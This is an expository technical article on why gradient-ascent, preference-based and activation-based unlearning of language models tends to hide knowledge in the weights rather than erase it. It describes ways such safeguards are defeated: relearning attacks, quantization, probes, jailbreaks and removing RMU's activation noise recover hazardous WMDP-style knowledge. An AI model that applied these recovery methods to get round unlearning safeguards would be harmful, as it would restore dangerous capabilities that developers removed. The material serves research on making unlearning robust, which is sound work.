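# Why gradient-ascent and preference-based unlearning tend to suppress knowledge instead of erasing it

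## What gradient ascent and preference-based unlearning train a model to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge, without training it again from scratch. Privacy law in the European Union and California gives people a right to demand deletion of their data, copyright holders object to models that reproduce their books, and developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining without the unwanted documents would work in principle, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) judge it generally infeasible for large language models in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a review of more than 180 papers. Most methods therefore fine-tune the finished model, training it a little further on a small set of examples with a new objective.

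Two especially common unlearning objectives are gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, and objectives adapted from those used to train chatbots on human preferences. Both can stop a model from giving the targeted answers, but there is considerable evidence that the knowledge often remains in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

### The losses

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a number $z_i$, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

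$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to one, so a token's probability depends on how large its logit is compared with the others. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for a model with weights $\theta$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which makes the training text more likely.

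Unlearning needs a forget set of examples whose knowledge the model should lose and a retain set of examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the common objective as a forget loss plus $\lambda$ times a retain loss, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

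Most of the examples below come from two benchmarks. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of these authors. WMDP, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It has 4,157 questions in one version of the paper and 3,668 in the release that *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes.

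Gradient ascent (GA) flips the sign of the ordinary loss on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Minimising this makes the forget-set answers less likely. The rationale is that training on those examples once pushed their loss down, so pushing it back up should approximately undo the training. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds the retain loss:

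$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The gradient ascent (GA) loss has no lower bound, because it keeps falling as an answer's probability approaches zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran GA alone on TOFU and saw what they call catastrophic collapse. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish.

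Their remedy starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

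Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. To use DPO for unlearning, researchers take the forget-set answer as $y_l$ and a refusal such as "I do not know the answer" as $y_w$. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the true answer less likely, relative to the reference model. Maini and colleagues found this objective unstable on TOFU and used ordinary training towards refusals instead. Zhang and colleagues got DPO to run, but their models also tended to answer common-sense questions with "I don't know".

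Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO with the preferred response left out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \pi_\theta(y|x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The ratio $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. It starts at 1 and shrinks as unlearning proceeds, and the NPO loss shrinks with it towards its lower bound of zero. With $\beta = 1$, making an answer a hundred times less likely reduces its NPO loss from about 1.39 to 0.02, which leaves little room for further reduction. The same change lowers the GA loss by about 4.6, and the next factor of a hundred would lower it by another 4.6. The parameter $\beta$ controls how soon the NPO loss flattens out, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the gradient of NPO approaches that of GA.

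Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the simplified setting of logistic regression, the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps under GA, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. SimNPO, a variant from Fan and colleagues, drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length instead.

NPO is thus much gentler than GA, but it is not obviously a different kind of procedure. Every term in these losses is the probability of a particular string after a particular prompt, and both methods train a model to make certain strings unlikely.

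### Suppression and erasure

A model can stop giving an answer because of suppression, where it no longer expresses knowledge that its weights still hold, or erasure, where the weights no longer carry information about the targeted fact. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys unlearning methods, sorts them by which of the two their designers intended, and places GA and NPO among those meant to remove knowledge. It also reviews findings that many such methods behave in practice like suppression.

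Unlearning is traditionally judged against an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Good unlearning should produce a model that nobody can tell apart from the oracle. TOFU makes the oracle easy to approximate because its fictitious authors appear nowhere in the pretraining data, so Maini and colleagues only need to fine-tune a pretrained model on the authors to be retained. They then compare this model with the unlearned one using a "truth ratio", the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one. For the question of which genre the fictitious Carmen Montenegro writes in, the ratio would compare wrong answers such as "Romance" with a paraphrase of "Historical Fiction". The unlearned model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models' distributions of truth ratios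 (a p-value above 0.05). Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, only NPO with a retain loss passed when forgetting 10% of TOFU while keeping most of the model's usefulness.

This test is demanding, but it measures only outputs. Two models with very different weights can give the same distribution of answers to one set of questions.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a criterion for the weights themselves. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949, with training data to match. If unlearning has erased the fact, the weights in that world should not differ predictably from the weights in ours. Random variation between training runs is allowed, but no difference may trace back to the answer. Formally, let $Y$ be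 the answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Erasure requires

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells an observer on average about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. The definition applies to facts that one cannot practically guess from general knowledge. Anyone with a basic sense of history can rule out a WHO founded a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to remove that.

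The criterion requires more than stopping the model from giving the right answer. Suppose GA makes "1948" conspicuously improbable and leaves "1949" alone. The model no longer answers correctly, but anyone who inspects its probabilities can infer the answer from the gap between the two. The mutual information is therefore not zero, partly because of the unlearning itself. Safety may not require meeting this criterion. Deeb and Roger concede that making information hard enough to reach could suffice in principle, though they think resistance to attack is difficult to assess directly.

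Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned model and checks whether the knowledge comes back faster or more fully than it would in an oracle model. The oracle model serves as a baseline, which is needed because any model will learn a fact from training data that contains it. Deeb and Roger point out that without this baseline, recovery after a given number of steps does not show whether the information was hidden or gone.

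Their own version avoids the problem by splitting the facts to be forgotten into two independent groups, training on one and testing only on the other. In a check using randomly generated birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test group after training on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. A high score on the test group is therefore good evidence that the model still had the knowledge before this training. A low score is weaker evidence of erasure, because some methods make fine-tuning slower without removing anything, and if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, uncovering some of them might not uncover the others.

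A probe is a small separate predictor, often linear, trained to read a piece of information from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the computation, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the knowledge can be stored in weights that the prompt did not engage or in a form that a simple predictor cannot read. Li and colleagues proposed an unlearning method, now known as RMU, that scrambles activations on hazardous text, and they cited the failure of linear probes as evidence that it was robust. But Deeb and Roger note that jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) still extract the knowledge from RMU models, and their own retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy in the model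 that Li and colleagues had released.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

The distinction between hidden and erased knowledge is easier to understand if you know where a model stores knowledge. Modern language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and then the MLP, or feed-forward part, processes each position separately.

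Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the MLP part as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\text{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Each key $\mathbf{k}_i$ is a pattern that the input matches to some degree. The function $f$ turns the degree of match into a coefficient (a common choice of $f$ sets negative values to zero), which scales the stored value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$. If the coefficient is zero, the value vector contributes nothing to the layer's output but remains in the weights.

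To test this reading, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the training passages that activated each one most. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory. Each fact therefore can't be assumed to sit in a single memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value view as one interpretation of these layers.

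*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the right answer, "Apple", by blocking parts of the computation and observing the effect on the prediction. Early MLP layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of the subject, here Beats Music. Information about the relation, ownership, then passes to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute from the subject and carries it to that last position, where the model forms its output. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

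Recall therefore depends on a series of steps, and disrupting any of them can keep the model from producing "Apple". Fine-tuning could change the value vectors that store the association. It could also leave those vectors intact and either lower the coefficients that weight them or disrupt the attention that carries the result onward.

### Knowledge that comes back

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, that unlearned models gave forgotten answers again after further training on "benign" text, which was related to the forgotten material but did not contain the answers to the test questions.

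One of their experiments used TOFU. Before unlearning, a model could complete a list of books by the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti with the title "Le Petit Sultan". After gradient ascent, it produced "Tensor Law" instead. The researchers then trained it on question-answer pairs about the author that never mentioned the missing book, and it produced "Le Petit Sultan" again. Across the test questions, this attack recovered the missing keywords more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

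For WMDP, Hu and colleagues had a language model write general paragraphs from public articles and checked that none contained a direct answer to the test questions. Another language model graded the unlearned model's free-text answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. The score fell to 1.67 after GA, 1.09 after GradDiff and 1 after NPO, and relearning on the paragraphs raised all three to between 5 and 5.2. These models were unlearned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Hu and colleagues found LoRA unlearning especially easy to reverse, but models that had all their weights updated during unlearning recovered too.

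The book title is arguably stronger evidence than the grader's score, because a model could not produce that invented title just by becoming fluent again. The grader scored how good and relevant an answer was, so an unlearned model that produces broken text would gain points from fluency alone.

A smaller experiment suggests that such recovery can happen because unlearning makes two associated names improbable without breaking the association between them. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair, and then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". This made "Mark" more likely too, though no relearning example contained it. The longest relearning run restored the pair every time when the original lists contained seven repetitions of it, 23% of the time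 with three repetitions, and never with one.

Deeb and Roger later found the same, recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge can also return without further training. On a benchmark of news articles, unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the forgotten material. Rounding their weights to 4 bits, a routine step to save memory, raised this to roughly 54%.

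## Why the forget loss cannot tell hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge

One explanation for this recovery starts from the loss, since training rewards only what the loss measures. GA, GradDiff and NPO measure only output probabilities, so their losses have the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \ell\big(f_\theta(x_1), \ldots, f_\theta(x_n)\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output distribution on the $i$-th training prompt. The weights $\theta$ enter only through these outputs, so two models with the same outputs on these prompts have the same loss, however different their weights are. A large language model has billions of weights, and the forget and retain sets constrain them only through a limited number of prompts. Many settings of the weights will therefore give the same outputs. Some of these settings may contain the targeted fact and others not, and nothing in the loss favours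 the ones without it. Statisticians would call the presence of the fact non-identifiable, meaning that the measured quantities do not determine it.

Adding more prompts would not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, proved that even the outputs on every possible input can leave the question open. Take any model that passes an output test, with hidden features $h_g(x)$ and output layer $V$. Now attach the hidden features $h_f(x)$ of the original model, and connect them to the output with weights of zero:

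$$\begin{bmatrix} V & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} h_g(x) \\ h_f(x) \end{bmatrix} + b = V h_g(x) + b$$

The padded model has exactly the same outputs, so it gets the same score on any test of outputs. But a linear probe on its features can recover anything a probe could recover from the original model.

Deleting an image classifier's output unit for one class stops it from ever naming that class but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 14 ways of making a small network forget the handwritten digit 3. Almost all of them, including deleting the output unit, brought accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, so the researchers could not rank the methods by the networks' outputs but could rank them with probes. After gradient-based unlearning, a new output layer relearned the digit better than it did on networks retrained without any 3s.

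They did not test language models. Deleting a language model's output unit for "1948" would not work, because the model needs that token elsewhere. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) describes how a language model could hide a fact instead. The model's last layer turns a hidden vector $R$ into logits $WR + b$. Suppose $R$ encodes the fact along some direction $v$, and $Wv$ has the same value for every token. Moving $R$ along $v$ then raises all the logits equally, and the softmax cancels this out. The hidden vector can therefore carry any amount of information about the fact along $v$ without changing the output probabilities.

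That shows only what is possible, so Reisizadeh and colleagues also examined models after real unlearning runs. For each layer, they trained a new output layer, called a probe, on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the remaining 20%. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe on a layer shortly before the last gave the correct year, 2005. A single correct year could be a lucky guess. The memorised news articles are better evidence, because probes on several layers still recovered a significant amount of their wording after NPO had reduced verbatim recall at the output to almost nothing.

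### When hiding scores better than erasing

The loss as described so far favors neither hiding a fact nor erasing it. GA and NPO often favor hiding it, because both losses keep falling after the answer's probability drops below chance.

When a question has two possible answers, the softmax gives the correct one a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is its lead over the other in logits. A lead of 5 gives $p = 0.993$. Erasing the fact removes the lead, so $p$ falls to 0.5. Training could instead leave the fact in place and add a bias, a constant that lowers the correct answer's logit whenever this question comes up.

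| State of the model | Lead $d$ | $p$ | GA loss | NPO loss ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 13.86 |
| Fact erased | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 13.19 |
| Fact kept, bias of −5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 13.19 |
| Fact kept, bias of about −9.6 | −4.6 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 9.79 |

A bias of −5 gives the same loss as erasure, so the loss does not identify which one occurred. The larger bias gives a much lower loss than erasure under both objectives, even though the model still computes the original lead of 5 and the probability would return to 0.993 without the bias.

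Training also would not stop if it happened to erase the fact along the way. The slope of the GA loss with respect to $d$ is $1-p$, which is about 0.007 at the start and 0.5 at chance, so training pushes the correct answer down about 75 times harder once the fact is gone than it did at the start. NPO multiplies this slope by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, but with $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is still 0.97 at chance.

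Real training runs overshoot in the same way. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied GradDiff for 100 steps to a small model that had learned English and Korean, with Korean as the forget set. The average loss per Korean token rose from 3.5 to between 31 and 35, depending on the learning rate. A model that spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5.

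How much this matters depends on how likely the right answer is by chance. On WMDP's four-option questions, guessing is right 25% of the time. For open-ended answers, chance is much closer to zero. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) estimates that a model would guess the next token of a TOFU answer correctly about 1% of the time. If erasing a fact lowers the probability of its answer to 0.01, the GA loss is −4.6, the same as for the larger bias in the table. Suppression then has no advantage over erasure unless training pushes the probability below 0.01.

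Some open-ended answers, however, are easier to guess than others. A model never trained on text about the fictitious Carmen Montenegro might still give "Historical Fiction" a fair probability as her genre, because it is a common one. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", makes the related point that a retrained model may give similar outputs some probability if the information remains elsewhere in its training data. Pushing the probability of every forget-set answer towards zero will therefore overshoot for some questions but not others.

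### Training towards a perfect target

If the problem with GA and NPO is that they push the probability of answers too low, a loss that targets the outputs of a truly ignorant model might produce such a model. Lee and colleagues tested this idea in its most favourable form by training a model to copy an oracle.

The experiment had two settings. In the language setting, a reference model with 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an oracle of the same design trained on only the English. In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million parameters. The reference model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mixed with ordinary English text, while the oracle's training data left out multiplication and division.

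Next they trained the reference model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both the retain and the forget data. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. It covers the whole distribution over next tokens, so it gives far more guidance than the probability of one unwanted answer. They also trained a randomly initialised model of the same size on the same targets. The divergence fell close to zero for both students, so they and the oracle behaved almost identically.

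Finally, Lee and colleagues trained all three on the forget data for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They repeated this at ten learning rates and recorded the best result an attacker could have obtained at each point. At every learning rate, the student that had started as the reference model regained Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle, and the student that had started from random weights relearned at about the oracle's pace.

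The two students had the same architecture, training data, targets and loss, and differed only in their starting weights. Poor targets cannot explain the fast relearning, since the targets came from a model that really lacked the knowledge, and the student with random starting weights learned from them without acquiring it. Of the three models, only the reference student had weights that had once encoded the missing ability.

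The oracle and the random student also provide the baseline a relearning test needs. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests introduce substantial new information into the model, but here all three models were trained on the same data during the test.

The language reference model had seen twice as much text as the oracle, so part of its speed could come from better general features. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the gap also appeared in arithmetic, where the reference model and its oracle had trained for the same number of steps. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a whole language is a very different target from a single fact. But a language model that has to forget a birthday from a handful of examples gets much less guidance than these students did.

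It may seem odd that two models with matching outputs can relearn at such different speeds. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, explain it for the simplest case, in which further training changes only the final linear layer. One step on example $i$ changes the output on example $j$ by

$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)\big)\,g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\phi(x)$ the features that reach the final layer, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Two models with the same outputs have the same $g_i$, but the dot product depends on their features. If a model's features still represent the forgotten examples as similar, a correction on one of them carries over to the others. Dolgova and colleagues proved that the two models stay in agreement after every such step only if all these dot products match. Relearning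 thus depends on exactly the part of the network that a loss on outputs leaves undetermined.

Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that the starting weights still influence the model after unlearning. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports that the internal activations of every unlearned model it examined resembled the original model's more than those of a retrained one. But *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) found that some methods produced activations far from both, including one that reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class by badly damaging the network. A mismatch with a retrained model therefore does not by itself show that the old knowledge survived, so relearning is a more informative test.

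### Losses on internal activations

If losses on outputs leave the inside of the network undetermined, a loss on the inside might do better. RMU, the activation-scrambling method from Li and colleagues, is the best-known attempt. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x) - h_{\text{ref}}^{(l)}(x)\big\|^2$$

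Here $h^{(l)}$ denotes the activations at one chosen layer $l$. On the forget set, the first term pushes these activations towards a fixed random vector $u$ scaled by $c$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps them close to the original model's activations on the retain set.

This loss does rule out some forms of hiding. Adding a bias to the final logits, as in the two-answer example, would not reduce the loss, because it leaves the activations at layer $l$ unchanged. If the first term reached zero, every piece of forget-set text would produce the same vector at that layer, and later layers could not distinguish one hazardous question from another. For a version of RMU that acts on the final layer, Shkabrii and colleagues proved that a standard measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the next token is at most a constant times RMU's forget loss. Driving that loss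 to zero would therefore make the activations uninformative about the next token, at least on the texts used for training.

But the same argument applies to activations. Many settings of the weights give the same activations at layer $l$ on a given set of texts, and some of them still compute the old activations and then mask them with the random vector. The loss also doesn't depend on the weights after layer $l$, which can be most of the network, so any knowledge stored there can remain unchanged. Dang and colleagues found RMU less effective in middle and later layers, where the activations can be larger than the target vector and the loss fails to converge.

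RMU seems to hide a good deal of knowledge without deleting it. Arditi and Chughtai, in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), concluded that it works mostly by flooding the model's activations with "junk" on hazardous text. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. RMU may have erased the rest or blocked it in some other way.

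RMU models also relearned quickly in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes to write out full answers from the hidden layers, and the probes recovered substantially more from the RMU model than its multiple-choice score suggested. By that score, RMU had looked much more thorough than NPO, with cited accuracies on WMDP's biology questions of 31.2% after RMU and 42.5% after NPO. A loss on activations can detect more kinds of hiding than a loss on outputs, but it still measures what the network computes on certain texts, not what its weights contain.

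### What the argument leaves open

Non-identifiability shows that a model can reach a low forget loss without erasing the knowledge, but not that training will produce such a model. Two models with the same loss can have different gradients, and where training ends depends on where it starts and which path it takes. Hiding knowledge is also not always possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if a model is only a linear output layer on known, fixed features, its outputs on enough independent inputs completely determine its weights, so the weights cannot hold anything that those outputs don't reveal.

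The randomly initialised student of Lee and colleagues shows the limits of the argument most clearly. Its loss, like the reference student's, did not penalise hidden knowledge. A student with hidden knowledge of Korean that still matched the oracle's outputs would have scored equally well. The randomly initialised student ended up without that knowledge because its starting weights did not contain it and training did not require it to learn Korean.

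Dolgova and colleagues analysed a toy network that can classify its inputs using either an easy shortcut or a more complex pattern. The forget-set examples cancel out the pattern, so training on all the data teaches the network the shortcut, while retraining without those examples teaches it the pattern. Starting from the network trained on all the data, GA eventually reaches the same balance between the two as retraining, but when the shortcut is strong enough, this takes almost as long as retraining from scratch. The network has to learn something new as well as drop something old, so it is an imperfect model of forgetting a fact. But it shows that an objective can lead to the right features in the long run and still fail in runs short enough to make unlearning worthwhile.

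*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) concludes that when a model has been trained in several stages, no method that uses only gradients from the forget set can match retraining unless it takes the order of those stages into account. Two models that learned the same material in different orders can therefore respond differently to the same unlearning procedure.

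The form of the loss explains why suppression is an acceptable solution, and why it often scores better than erasure under GA and NPO. A second cause must explain why training so often keeps a fact that was in the starting weights.

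## Where probability goes when an answer is pushed down

Training starts from weights that hold the fact and moves them in whatever direction lowers the forget loss fastest. The softmax strongly influences that direction. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability the forget-set answer loses must go to other answers. Most of it tends to go to answers that were already likely, which are often paraphrases of the same fact.

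### Two cheap ways to lower a probability

The log-probability of a target token $t$ is

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

Training can make the target less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of its competitors. A small increase in a competitor's logit reduces the target's probability in proportion to the probability the competitor already has, so the same increase has 80,000 times the effect for a competitor at 0.08 as for one at 0.000001.

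Suppose a model assigns probability 0.90 to the target, 0.08 to a synonym, and the remaining 0.02 to thousands of other tokens. Lowering the target's logit by a small amount $\epsilon$ reduces $\log p_t$ by $0.10\,\epsilon$. Raising the synonym's logit by $\epsilon$ reduces $\log p_t$ by almost as much, $0.08\,\epsilon$. As with the bias in the earlier two-answer example, neither change has to alter the stored fact.

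Suppose training lowers the target's logit until its probability is negligible and leaves the other logits alone. The other tokens then keep their ratios to one another, and the synonym's new probability is

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t} = \frac{0.08}{0.10} = 0.80$$

In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive this formula and conclude that a model unlearned this way forgets the word but recalls the concept through the synonym.

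Gradient ascent does not leave the other logits alone, however. A step of size $\eta$ lowers the target's logit by $\eta(1-p_t)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta p_i$, so the synonym rises while rare tokens barely move. If the logits could move freely, in small steps, until the target reached 0.01, the synonym would take nearly everything:

| | Target | Synonym | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
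| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Only the target's logit falls | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| All logits follow the gradient | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the model is more certain of the synonym than it ever was of the target.

If the target instead has no strong runner-up and thousands of tokens share the remaining probability, each gets only a tiny upward push and the probability stays scattered. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2025) found both patterns by comparing the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning. Llama 2 started with several plausible candidates. After NPO, the token that had ranked second ranked first, while after GA, random tokens ranked highest. Gemma 2 started with nearly all its probability on one token, and suppressing that token left a flatter distribution over random ones.

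### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration of probability on already likely answers the squeezing effect. They used it to explain why training with DPO for too long makes even the preferred answers less likely. Pushing down the rejected answer mostly shifts probability to the answer that was already most likely, and the preferred answer can lose probability along with the rest.

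The effect grows stronger as the target answer becomes less likely. The upward pushes on the other logits add up to $\eta(1-p_t)$, which is only $0.1\,\eta$ when the target has probability 0.90 but almost $\eta$ when it has probability 0.001. Suppose the target is at 0.001, the top answer at 0.80 and the second choice at 0.15. One step with $\eta = 1$ raises the top answer to about 0.89 and cuts the second choice to about 0.09. The target could lose at most 0.001, so nearly all of the top answer's gain came from answers that the loss did not target.

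*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, likewise finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns low probability. A forget-set answer starts out likely, but unlearning turns it into an easy negative. GA then keeps pushing the answer's probability down at almost full strength, whereas NPO's gradient fades, as *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes.

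In a real network, the logits cannot move freely, because the same weights produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland capture this by splitting the effect of one training step on answer $y_u$ into three factors. For another answer $y_o$ to the same prompt,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o|x) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(y_o)\, \mathcal{K}(y_o, y_u)\, \mathcal{G}(y_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which drives the update. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a step on $y_u$ moves the logits of $y_o$, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for the softmax. A paraphrase usually has a large $\mathcal{K}$ with the original answer, so lowering the original's probability can also lower the paraphrase's, even though the softmax pushes it up.

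Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, observed the same two opposing effects in ordinary fine-tuning, with the signs reversed. Training on an answer first raised the probability of its paraphrases, because they are similar to it, and later lowered that probability as the softmax effect became the stronger of the two. The algebra alone therefore doesn't determine whether a paraphrase gains or loses probability during unlearning, so this has to be measured.

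### What happens to paraphrases

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget 10% of TOFU's authors. They scored its answers with three common metrics: the probability of the original answer, a version of the truth ratio, and ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of the original answer reappear in the same order. Low scores are supposed to indicate forgetting.

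After gradient ascent, all three scores were zero. When asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, the model repeated the word "always" until it ran out of space.

NPO kept the model fluent. Asked in which language the fictitious Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes, it replied "She mainly writes in English", which is correct. The metrics nevertheless suggested substantial forgetting:

| | Probability | ROUGE-L | Truth ratio |
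|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| After NPO | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

"English" is weak evidence of surviving knowledge, since a model with no knowledge of the author might well guess it. Some of the other published examples are weaker still. One question asks how being born in Baghdad influenced an author's work, and the reply is treated as a leak because it mentions Baghdad, which is already in the question. A better example concerns Xin Lee Williams, who wrote "The Town That Drowned". When asked for another of the author's books on that theme, the NPO model correctly named "The Village That Vanished". The question reveals the pattern of the title, but hardly the exact words.

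Two further experiments tested whether such cases are typical. Li, Wang and colleagues collected varied answers from the original model and sorted them into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the least likely 40%. A language model then judged how close each answer's meaning was to the original answer. The most likely group was the closest. The NPO model's answers scored only slightly below that group, above the middle group, and far above those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. The retrained model is a control, which the single examples lack. It had learned the same style of answer from the other authors, so neither style nor lucky guessing readily explains the gap.

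They also tracked the probabilities of the three groups during unlearning. Under both GA and NPO, the most likely group at first gained probability as the original answers lost it. GA later destroyed that gain along with the rest of the model's abilities, but the gain persisted under NPO. At least in this setting, the softmax effect outweighed the tendency of similar answers to lose probability together.

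### Suppressing the alternatives as well

If probability moves to the model's next-best answers, an obvious remedy is to push those down too. Li, Wang and colleagues propose two forms of this remedy, which they call bootstrapping because the model's own confident predictions become additional forgetting targets.

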